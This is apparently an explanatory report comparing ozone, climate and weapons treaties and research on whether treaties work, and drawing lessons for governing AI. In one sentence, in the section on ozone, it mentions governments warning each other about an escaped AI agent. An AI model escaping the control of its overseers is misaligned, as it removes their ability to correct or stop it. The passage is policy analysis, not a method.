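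The United States would have gained from cutting CFCs whatever other countries did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. It still needed them to join, because if it had acted alone, their growing emissions would have made the damage by 2100 nearly as great as if it had done nothing.

### How the treaty changed incentives

Other countries had weaker reasons to act. Poorer countries used few CFCs but expected to need many more refrigerators. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for over 90 per cent of its CFCs.

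Trade restrictions made it costly to stay out of the treaty. Parties had to stop trading CFCs with countries outside it, and later to stop importing products that contained CFCs from those countries. A country that sold 40 per cent of its refrigerators to parties would lose those sales if it stayed out and kept using CFCs. If more of its customers joined and that share rose to 80 per cent, it would have little reason to stay out. Each new member therefore added to the pressure on the rest. The restrictions also limited leakage, which is the movement of production to countries without controls. DuPont had warned about leakage because it didn't want to give up CFCs and then lose customers to a factory abroad.

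Poorer countries also got extra time and money. They could increase their use of CFCs up to a set level for ten years, then had ten more years to halve it. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the added costs of switching. The fund also helps countries train refrigeration technicians and strengthen their regulations, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026).

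Expert panels review the science and the available technology at least every four years, and governments can then tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, as long as it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting. The change then binds every party without new ratification. Governments could therefore start with a compromise and improve it. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for richer countries forward to 1996. By then ICI had seen that it could make money from substitutes, and the Europeans were pushing for a firm timetable.

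All UN members have joined the protocol. They have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to a 2022 assessment cited in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that American government researchers now expect the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026.

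The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979, but the UN's Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to unusually strong winds around Antarctica. According to research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), space debris and rising emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals used as industrial raw materials could still delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

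Funding may also be shrinking. Governments gave the Multilateral Fund a record $965 million for 2024–2026, and the treaty's technology panel estimated that it would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. In November 2026 governments approved $695 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). That would be a cut of more than a quarter, but the figure needs confirming because it has the same digits as the previous one in a different order and could be a misprint.

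### Three attempts at a climate treaty

The UN climate convention of 1992 was a framework treaty like the Vienna Convention. It aimed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate and required governments to report on their emissions, but it set no binding limits on emissions, largely because the United States resisted them.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels by 2008–2012, but set no limits for China and India. A few months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate had voted 95–0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton never asked the Senate to ratify the protocol, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. It took effect without the United States in 2005.

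Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its emissions target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 per cent, but it could escape this penalty by leaving. Canada's emissions were far above its target when it announced its withdrawal in December 2011, and it left a year later, about two weeks before the first period ended.

The economist Scott Barrett calculated in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* (1998) that the Kyoto Protocol's emissions cuts would bring the world more benefits than costs if countries made them cheaply. But he warned that the cuts might be very expensive, and that countries might not make the promised cuts at all. He later called Kyoto "an example of how not to construct a treaty", according to *Scott Barrett*, a World Economics page on his work.

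The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires each country to submit a target of its own choosing and report on its progress, but countries have no legal duty to meet their targets. These terms persuaded nearly every country to join, including China and India, but did little to stop free-riding. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, without a penalty either time. It still has the general duty to prevent climate harm that the International Court of Justice described in 2025.

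The UN Environment Programme's annual report compares countries' pledges with their emissions. *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (Mail & Guardian, 2026) reports that global emissions were about 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, too close to the 2024 figure to show whether they had peaked. Current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. Warming would be 2.6°C if countries kept their pledges and continued with similar efforts, and about 2.1°C if they also met their net-zero targets. The pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent by 2035, but the report's most ambitious path requires 45 per cent.

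Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025) reports that the 2025 edition expected 2.3 to 2.5°C of warming if countries kept their pledges. The outlook has since become slightly worse, which one of the report's authors blamed on the American withdrawal and upward revisions to past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

Governments still give the Paris Agreement some credit. A draft decision from the November 2026 climate summit, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), says that the agreement "is working". It notes that some projections before Paris were for more than 4°C of warming, compared with about 2.6°C under current pledges. But the lower figure assumes that countries will keep promises they have often broken, so the 2.8°C expected under current policies is a fairer comparison. Wind and solar power also became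 much cheaper over the same period, and some of that drop in price would have happened without the agreement. Paris probably helped by making governments publish and update plans, but it hasn't penalized the countries that do least.

### Incentives or treaty design?

Barrett and Sunstein agree on much of the explanation but emphasise different parts. Barrett puts more weight on enforcement and leakage, arguing that Montreal's trade restrictions made it worthwhile to join and comply, and that Kyoto had nothing comparable. Sunstein puts more weight on what the United States expected to gain for itself. It expected huge health benefits from Montreal at a small cost, whereas prominent studies suggested that it would lose overall from Kyoto, even if every country complied.

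Barrett and Sunstein's disagreement matters for anyone who wants to copy the Montreal Protocol. If Barrett is right, a well-designed treaty can change what reluctant countries want to do, but if Sunstein is right, the design won't help much until the leading powers already want to act. Sunstein's best evidence is that the United States and several other countries cut their CFC use earlier and further than the protocol required. But this doesn't explain why poorer countries with little to gain also joined. National interest seems to explain why the leading countries acted, and the trade rules, fund and extra time explain why many others followed.

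Daniel Magraw, an environmental lawyer, argued that Sunstein had underestimated a simpler difference, which is that a "much broader set of activities" causes climate change and countries need far more kinds of measures to deal with it (Magraw 2008). A government could end most CFC use by regulating a few chemical companies and the industries they supplied. To end carbon emissions, it must change how people travel, heat their homes, farm, and make steel and cement.

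Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are a useful test of these explanations. Companies adopted them to replace CFCs, and they don't harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments added the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, committing countries to cut HFC use by 80 per cent by 2047. Meeting that commitment could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Countries that had struggled to agree on carbon dioxide agreed to binding cuts in another greenhouse gas when they had substitutes, a fund and an existing treaty to build on. This supports both Magraw and Barrett, because both gases warm the same atmosphere but the industry and the treaty were different.

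### Which of these features does AI have?

The table compares the three problems.

| Feature | Ozone | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of limits | Low | High, across the whole economy | Disputed, and could include military power |
| Number of sources | A few chemical companies | Nearly every business and household | Few makers of advanced chips, but many possible users of a copied model |
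| Substitutes | Ready within a few years | Cheap for much electricity, harder for steel or aviation | None for the most capable models |
| Trade measures | Restrictions on countries outside the treaty | None in Kyoto or Paris | National export controls, with no treaty to join |
| Timing of benefits | Over decades, but large even for one country acting alone | Mostly late and spread across the world | Unknown |

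AI most resembles the ozone case in its supply of chips. So few companies make the most advanced processors that a handful of governments could control the supply, much as they controlled CFCs. But a trained model, unlike a can of CFCs, isn't used up and can be copied indefinitely. A limit on chips would also weaken with time, because developers need fewer of them each year to reach the same ability. Limits on CFCs didn't have this problem, because the amount of gas needed to do the same damage wasn't falling.

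DuPont could also stop making CFCs and sell its customers another chemical that kept their food cold. An AI company that stopped building more capable models would have nothing else to offer customers who wanted one, and a government would have nothing to replace the military advantage it feared losing. However, a chatbot that refuses to undress people in photographs or help design a pathogen is nearly as useful to people who want it for other things. Rules about such features would be more like the American ban on CFCs in aerosols, which let people keep using refrigerators.

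The United States already restricts trade in AI chips, but a Chinese laboratory can't escape the American chip rule of November 2026 by improving its safeguards, whereas a country could end Montreal's trade restrictions by joining the treaty and accepting the same limits as everyone else. The American rule therefore gives China a reason to make its own chips but no reason to cooperate on safety. The United States could use the same controls to support an AI agreement by offering chips to any country that accepted the agreement's safeguards, but it would have to stop using the controls to protect its lead over China.

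Many poorer countries want computing power and skills before they want rules, so a fund like the Multilateral Fund could make safeguards more attractive to them. It would have to pay for access to the technology, and richer countries would need to contribute substantial sums. Climate talks show how easily this can fail. In Business Standard's *EU, Russia and Arab states derail COP31 talks*, a former Indian negotiator complained that the text of the 2026 summit gave poorer countries a roadmap for adaptation money but no figure. A ten-year delay like the Montreal Protocol's would suit AI badly because the technology changes so quickly.

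Governments could copy the Montreal Protocol's expert panels more easily. The UN panel on AI and the International AI Safety Report already review the evidence each year, but governments have no agreed limits to adjust when the evidence changes. The ozone experts can also measure gases in the air without anyone's permission, but air samples can't reveal a hidden AI training run. Atmospheric measurements suggest that emissions of the greenhouse gas HFC-23 don't match what countries report, according to KT Press.

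AI differs most from ozone in what a country expects to gain by acting alone. The EPA could estimate how many cancers would follow from a given loss of ozone, and CFCs gave no country a military lead. There is no agreed way to estimate how many deaths another large AI training run might cause, and a country that stopped such runs on its own might fall behind a rival. By Sunstein's reasoning, the United States and China would have little reason to lead on strict limits unless they came to believe that AI's dangers were large and that they would lose little by accepting limits.

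Uncertainty alone doesn't explain inaction, because governments signed the Montreal Protocol while they were still arguing about the science. The cuts were cheap, so governments would have lost little if the danger had been overstated. A government that warns others about an escaped AI agent also loses little if the danger turns out to be small. In this respect, incident warnings resemble the ozone cuts much more than a halt to frontier training would.

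## When have states limited dangerous weapons, and when have they failed?

Nearly every country has joined the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, with very different results. Most countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons have kept their promise. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and then secretly built a huge programme to make them. Governments have destroyed all the chemical weapons they declared, but Syria gassed its own people after it joined the ban. Countries have talked for more than a decade about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving the strike, but they still have no treaty.

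### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There are nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the bomb.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is a bargain between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build nuclear weapons in exchange for a right to civilian nuclear technology.

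The United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) together, though they had failed to agree on nuclear weapons 20 years earlier. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to hand control of dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One argues that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop anyone else from getting the bomb.

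The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members without nuclear weapons don't divert material from power stations and laboratories to bombs. Each government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal it and watch it with cameras. They compare what they find with the records, and the agency assumes that about 8 kilograms of missing plutonium would be enough for a country's first bomb.

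A government can evade this system by leaving a site off its declaration. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a secret weapons programme. Governments responded in 1997 with an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and test the surroundings for traces of nuclear work. More than 140 countries have adopted it, but it is voluntary.

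Members can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and UN sanctions have not made it give up its weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

The treaty probably deserves less credit than Kennedy's forecast suggests. His forecast was a warning, and several countries had other reasons not to build a bomb. West Germany and Japan had American protection, while South Korea and Taiwan stopped secret weapons work in the 1970s and 1980s largely because the United States pressed them to. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991. Still, inspections gave countries some assurance that their neighbours weren't building a bomb, and more of them might have built their own without it.

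Many members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty think the nuclear powers have not kept their promise to pursue disarmament. VOV World reported that the treaty's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed final document. But the world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, mainly because the United States and Russia cut their arsenals, partly under agreements with each other.

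New START, the last of these agreements, took effect in 2011. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory, and they exchanged data on their forces twice a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits.

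New START had some of the best verification of any arms agreement, and when Russia stopped cooperating, American officials did not think it had gone far above the limits. The treaty failed because relations between the two governments had collapsed. Even when verification shows that a rival is keeping an agreement, the rival may not want to renew it.

### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather, and could infect the side that used them. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks, and it had little interest in helping to develop a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy.

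The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on weapons using anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and other countries couldn't prove otherwise until Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and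 without inspections the United States had no good way to convince them that it wasn't.

In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to relevant sites. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, saying that visits would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of its biological defence work and its companies. This trade-off between transparency and security makes honest countries refuse inspectors. The talks worked by consensus, so American opposition was enough to end them.

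Biological material is also harder to check than nuclear material. A factory can use the same tank to grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and a government that hides one vial can regrow a stock it has destroyed. Inspectors might therefore have missed a government that cheated carefully, but they would have been much less likely to miss a network as large as Biopreparat.

### Chemical weapons

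The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993, soon after the Cold War ended. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks. Gas is much less useful against troops with masks and protective suits, but Iraq had shown what it could do to unprotected people when it killed thousands in the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988.

The chemical industry helped governments design inspections that would protect its commercial secrets. Members also agreed to restrict trade with countries outside the treaty, as parties to the Montreal Protocol had done, so companies had a reason to want their governments to join.

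Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) regularly visit chemical plants and watch countries destroy their weapons. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. The United States destroyed the last of its share in July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline. The other members tolerated the delay, probably because they could see the work continuing.

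No member asked for a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. An accusation can damage relations between governments, and it embarrasses the accuser if inspectors find nothing.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. But it had not declared everything. In 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons held the Syrian government responsible. Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate.

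The OPCW's members could get round that veto because they can make decisions by a two-thirds vote. In 2018 they voted to let the organisation identify attackers, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The suspension was a mild punishment for mass killing and did not bring down the government responsible. But the organisation's findings left an official record of who carried out several attacks, which a single country could have prevented if decisions had required consensus.

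### Autonomous weapons

A person who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The existing laws of war apply to these weapons, so an army cannot legally use them to attack civilians. Countries disagree about whether autonomous weapons also need new rules, and whether those rules should be binding.

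States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members can add a separate protocol for each type of weapon. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them in war. By May 2026, 111 countries had joined that protocol, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). So members can agree on a ban under the convention's consensus rule when no major military badly wants the weapon.

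In 2023 CCW members asked a group of government experts to agree on elements of an "instrument", which could mean a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. The mandate, set out in CCW's *Final report* (2025), also required the group to work by consensus. In March, Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, had found even elements with no legal force difficult to agree on. At that month's session, Belgium warned delegates against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

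Procedure also took up time. The members' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, and delegates skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks. The president had agreed to chair the meeting on the understanding that it would be short.

The experts adopted their elements on autonomous weapons on 4 September 2026, the chair told diplomats (UN, 2026). According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's description of the elements, countries should use these weapons under responsible human command and limit the types of target, the area and the length of an operation. They should be able to switch the weapons off where feasible, and guard against operators trusting the machine too much. Under the elements, people always remain responsible for an attack.

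These rules are sensible but mostly restate existing law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, objected that the experts had agreed on no specific prohibitions. A ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict had wide support but was missing from the final text.

Meanwhile, more countries were asking for a treaty. In September 2025, 42 said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a ban. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, including 66 of the convention's 128 members.

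The UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, produced much larger majorities. In a 2025 resolution, it asked the convention's members to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October 2026, its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on them to start negotiating. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The United States had voted for the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, but that resolution was mainly a request for a report on countries' views.

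The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Members brought several proposals for what the experts should do next. The table compares three of them with the decision in the conference's final document, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports them.

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
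| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Another proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | A text whose legal status is still open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The Americans argued that countries could apply a non-binding document immediately and revise it as technology changed, whereas a treaty would first need ratification. They also said that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The argument about speed has some force because armies are already using these weapons, but a government under pressure in a war can quickly abandon a non-binding promise.

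Delegates argued over a few words through the last night and finished after four in the morning on 21 November, according to the Greek news site InfoCom (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "develop" a text instead. In 2028 the experts will recommend whether the text should become a binding protocol, and their recommendation must also be by consensus. The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the result could also mix binding and non-binding parts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*.

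The members couldn't adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, so they never formally reviewed how well the convention was working. The final document doesn't name the countries that objected. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) mainly blames Russia, the United States and Israel for blocking the talks. LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site that cites The Guardian, says Russia deliberately dragged them out.

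Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that countries had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The decision is a small step forward because the experts will now write a full text instead of a list of elements, but any country that opposed a treaty in 2026 can still block one in 2028.

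The consensus rule explains only part of this. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did in 1997 when they banned landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and several European countries have recently left it because they fear Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would probably have the same problem. Japan argued in 2024 that rules would be effective only if countries with advanced technology took part.

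### What separates the successes from the failures?

The next table puts the same questions to each case.

| Agreement | What states limited | Why leading powers accepted or refused | How others could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons | Both superpowers feared new nuclear states | IAEA inspections of civilian material | Nine states have the bomb |
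| New START, 2010 | American and Russian long-range forces | Each could destroy the other, and both wanted predictability | Inspections, data exchanges and satellites | Expired in 2026 |
| Biological convention, 1972 | A whole class of weapon | Germs seemed unreliable in war | No inspectors | Secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical convention, 1993 | A whole class of weapon | Gas had limited value against protected troops | Inspectors at stockpiles and factories | All declared stocks destroyed, but Syria used gas |
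| Autonomous weapons talks, since 2014 | Nothing yet | The United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding rules | No agreed method | Drafting continues until 2028 |

Support from the leading powers seems to matter most to whether states agree on a limit at all. The superpowers backed all three weapons treaties, while the United States and Russia both oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons. This reasoning could be circular, because a government's signature is often the main evidence of what it wanted. But in two cases the change of mind came before the treaty. Nixon gave up biological weapons three years before the Biological Weapons Convention, and the superpowers agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons before they signed a worldwide ban.

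Military value helps explain which limits the leading powers want. They gave up biological and chemical weapons, which they thought they could do without, but kept their nuclear weapons. Drones that can find a target after the enemy jams their radio signal are extremely useful in Ukraine, so armies have a strong reason to keep them. Yet LB.ua lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or would accept one. A government may accept limits even on a useful weapon, especially if its enemy would have to accept them too.

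Mutual vulnerability made both superpowers more willing to limit their nuclear forces, but it wasn't enough to keep those limits in place. New START expired even though Russia and the United States could still destroy each other.

Inspection seems to matter more for whether countries keep a promise than for whether they make it. The biological and chemical conventions are the best pair to compare, since both ban a whole class of weapon that civilian factories could make. The larger known violation by a major power was the Soviet Union's breach of the biological convention, which has no inspectors. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the Soviet Union no longer existed when the chemical convention opened for signature. Russia has also faced accusations of keeping a secret chemical programme, most seriously after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in 2018.

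By these standards, a treaty limiting military AI would be hard to agree on and hard to verify. An agreement to keep the most dangerous AI away from terrorists has better prospects, because the United States and China would both be safer if it worked. The superpowers supported the NPT for a similar reason, as both wanted to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons.

### Where the nuclear comparison misleads

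It is harder to keep an AI model from spreading than a nuclear bomb. Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs, but the Soviet Union didn't test its own bomb until 1949, partly because it first had to produce the plutonium. A thief who copies an AI model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. Hatz discusses a proposal to control chips much as the IAEA controls uranium. The proposal acknowledges that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and that releasing a model's weights has no nuclear equivalent. A hidden vial of anthrax is a closer parallel, but the Biological Weapons Convention is not an encouraging precedent.

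Civilian and military uses are also easier to separate for uranium than for AI. In the fuel for most power stations, less than 5 per cent of the uranium is the type that sustains a chain reaction, whereas bombs typically use about 90 per cent. Inspectors can measure the percentage in a sample. No similar test exists for an AI model, because the skill that lets it repair a hospital's software may also let it hack the hospital. One of the works in Hatz's review suggests designing permitted and forbidden AI systems so that inspectors can tell them apart, but nobody has shown how to do that for a general-purpose model.

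Governments ran the first nuclear weapons programmes and owned the material, so they could promise each other to limit both. To limit frontier AI, they would first need laws that make private developers comply. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more useful precedent for AI because it requires each member to pass laws that bind its companies and to let inspectors into private plants.

Several works in the review, including one by Chesterman, add that AI has had no disaster like Hiroshima to unite governments.

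Hatz argues that the comparison is still valuable, partly because nuclear history shows what doesn't work. For the United States and China, the most relevant failure is the Baruch Plan. A freeze on AI that preserved the American lead would probably look to Beijing much as that plan looked to Moscow. The NPT also preserved a lead, but most countries accepted it because they got civilian technology in return and had little prospect of catching up. China did not join until 1992, long after it had built its own bomb, and it joined as one of the five countries that could keep their weapons.

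## How often do treaties work, and which past cases resemble AI?

Governments have made more than 250,000 treaties, so the famous agreements on ozone and weapons are a tiny part of the record. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combined the available statistical research on treaties across fields. It found that trade and finance treaties generally achieved their aims, while treaties in other fields had no measurable effect overall. This is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because it is very hard to know what countries would have done without a treaty.

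### What the review found

The team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, as Steven Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects in numbers. Only about 82 gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to an interview with his co-author Mathieu Poirier, Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

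These studies measured very different things, from child labour to pollution, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic. This is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. For example, if a treaty seems to cut a pollutant by 10 per cent and the standard error is 5 percentage points, the score is 2, which would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance. A cut of 2 per cent with a standard error of 1 point also scores 2. The scores measure how confident researchers can be that a treaty had an effect, but not how large the effect was. The team had originally planned to compare the sizes of effects, as set out in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016).

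*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that trade and finance treaties had consistently positive results, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did not. Outside trade and finance, treaties did better if they had enforcement, meaning a specific penalty that a court, committee or other legal authority could impose. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

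Treaties negotiated by a few countries also tended to do better than those from large forums. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiators weaken a text each time they accommodate another country. The AI agreements that include both the United States and China look unpromising by these standards, since most came from large gatherings and none penalizes violations.

The timing of the effects is more encouraging for declarations. Studies found the largest effects when they measured change from the date a treaty was signed, much smaller effects from ratification, and none from the date it took legal force. The team thinks negotiations may change behaviour by bringing officials together and attracting public attention. But a government may sign a treaty because it has already decided to change its policy, which would produce the same pattern.

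### What would have happened without the treaty?

Researchers can't randomly assign countries to treaties the way they assign patients to drugs. Countries choose which treaties to join, and those that already intend to behave well are more likely to join.

*Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?* (Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks, 2016) tested how badly this can mislead. It reran 94 statistical analyses from 16 published studies, on subjects such as torture and literacy, with one extra variable for whether a country belonged to the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor, the GATT. Membership should have had little or no effect on these outcomes, but it appeared to have a significant effect in about 34 per cent of the analyses, compared with the 10 per cent or so expected by chance. Joining a treaty on trade in endangered species also appeared to cut infant deaths by 8 per cent.

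Two of the largest benefits in the Hoffman review were side effects of the GATT: less child labour and easier migration. Chaudoin and colleagues give reason to distrust reported side effects like these. They expect that this bias usually makes treaties look better than they are, which would make the poor results in other fields even more discouraging.

In human rights, however, the bias may make treaties look less effective than they are. The review linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse human rights practices and more child labour. *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017) argues that monitors have become stricter over time, so a country can treat people better and still get a worse report. After adjusting for this, it finds that joining human rights treaties is associated with better compliance. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, reply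 that such findings may reflect improvements that were already under way. So researchers disagree even about whether these treaties do good or harm.

Publication bias adds to the uncertainty, because journals tend to prefer clear results and an academic who finds that a treaty did nothing may never submit the paper. The team searched for unpublished dissertations to reduce this problem, but could not include treaties that nobody had evaluated. Published estimates of the WTO's effect on trade show no sign of this bias, though they vary widely in size and even in direction.

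The method also suits some treaties much better than others. Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol on ozone, so there are no non-members to compare with. A treaty that prevented one nuclear war in a century would have almost no measurable effect in the other 99 years, and an agreement to prevent an AI catastrophe would have the same problem. Poirier and Hoffman accept that many treaties may have been "insufficiently studied" rather than useless.

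### Keeping promises that cost nothing

Most countries comply with most of their treaties, usually without anyone threatening to punish them. In the 1990s some scholars, whom their critics called the managerial school, concluded that penalties were largely unnecessary. They thought countries broke treaties mainly because the wording was vague, they lacked money or skilled officials, or circumstances changed, so they favored help and discussion over punishment.

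Downs, Rocke and Barsoom objected in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996) that countries choose which promises to make. They imagined a school board member who counts the mistakes at concerts in two districts. Her district's orchestras rehearse far less than the others but make no more mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks the possibility that her orchestras now play easier music.

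Downs and colleagues call a treaty's difficulty its depth of cooperation, meaning how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other goes back to high tariffs for a while. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal, so deeper cuts need longer punishments. Two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent punishment can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

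Arms control provides some of the best evidence for the view that states mostly keep treaties that require little of them. The first US-Soviet agreement on nuclear missiles, in 1972, froze land-based launchers at roughly the number each side already had or was building. The next one, in 1979, allowed the total number of warheads to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, which closely matched both countries' plans. By contrast, the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s required real sacrifices, and countries broke it repeatedly. Japan's cruiser Atago was 20 per cent larger than announced, and neither a lack of capable officials nor confusion about the ship's size explains the violation.

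One exception is the deep cuts in nuclear missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union made in the late 1980s and early 1990s without any agreed penalties. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was collapsing and might have cut its forces anyway. They may be right, but their reply shows how difficult their theory is to disprove. Nobody can observe what a country would have done without a treaty, so a critic can nearly always describe a successful agreement as shallow.

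The two papers seem to disagree about trade. Downs and colleagues argue that trade agreements could become deeper in the 1990s because the new WTO made retaliation against cheats more automatic, whereas the Hoffman review found that trade treaties worked with or without enforcement. This may be partly because they define enforcement differently. The review counted penalties from a legal authority, but a country can also raise its own tariffs against a partner that cheats.

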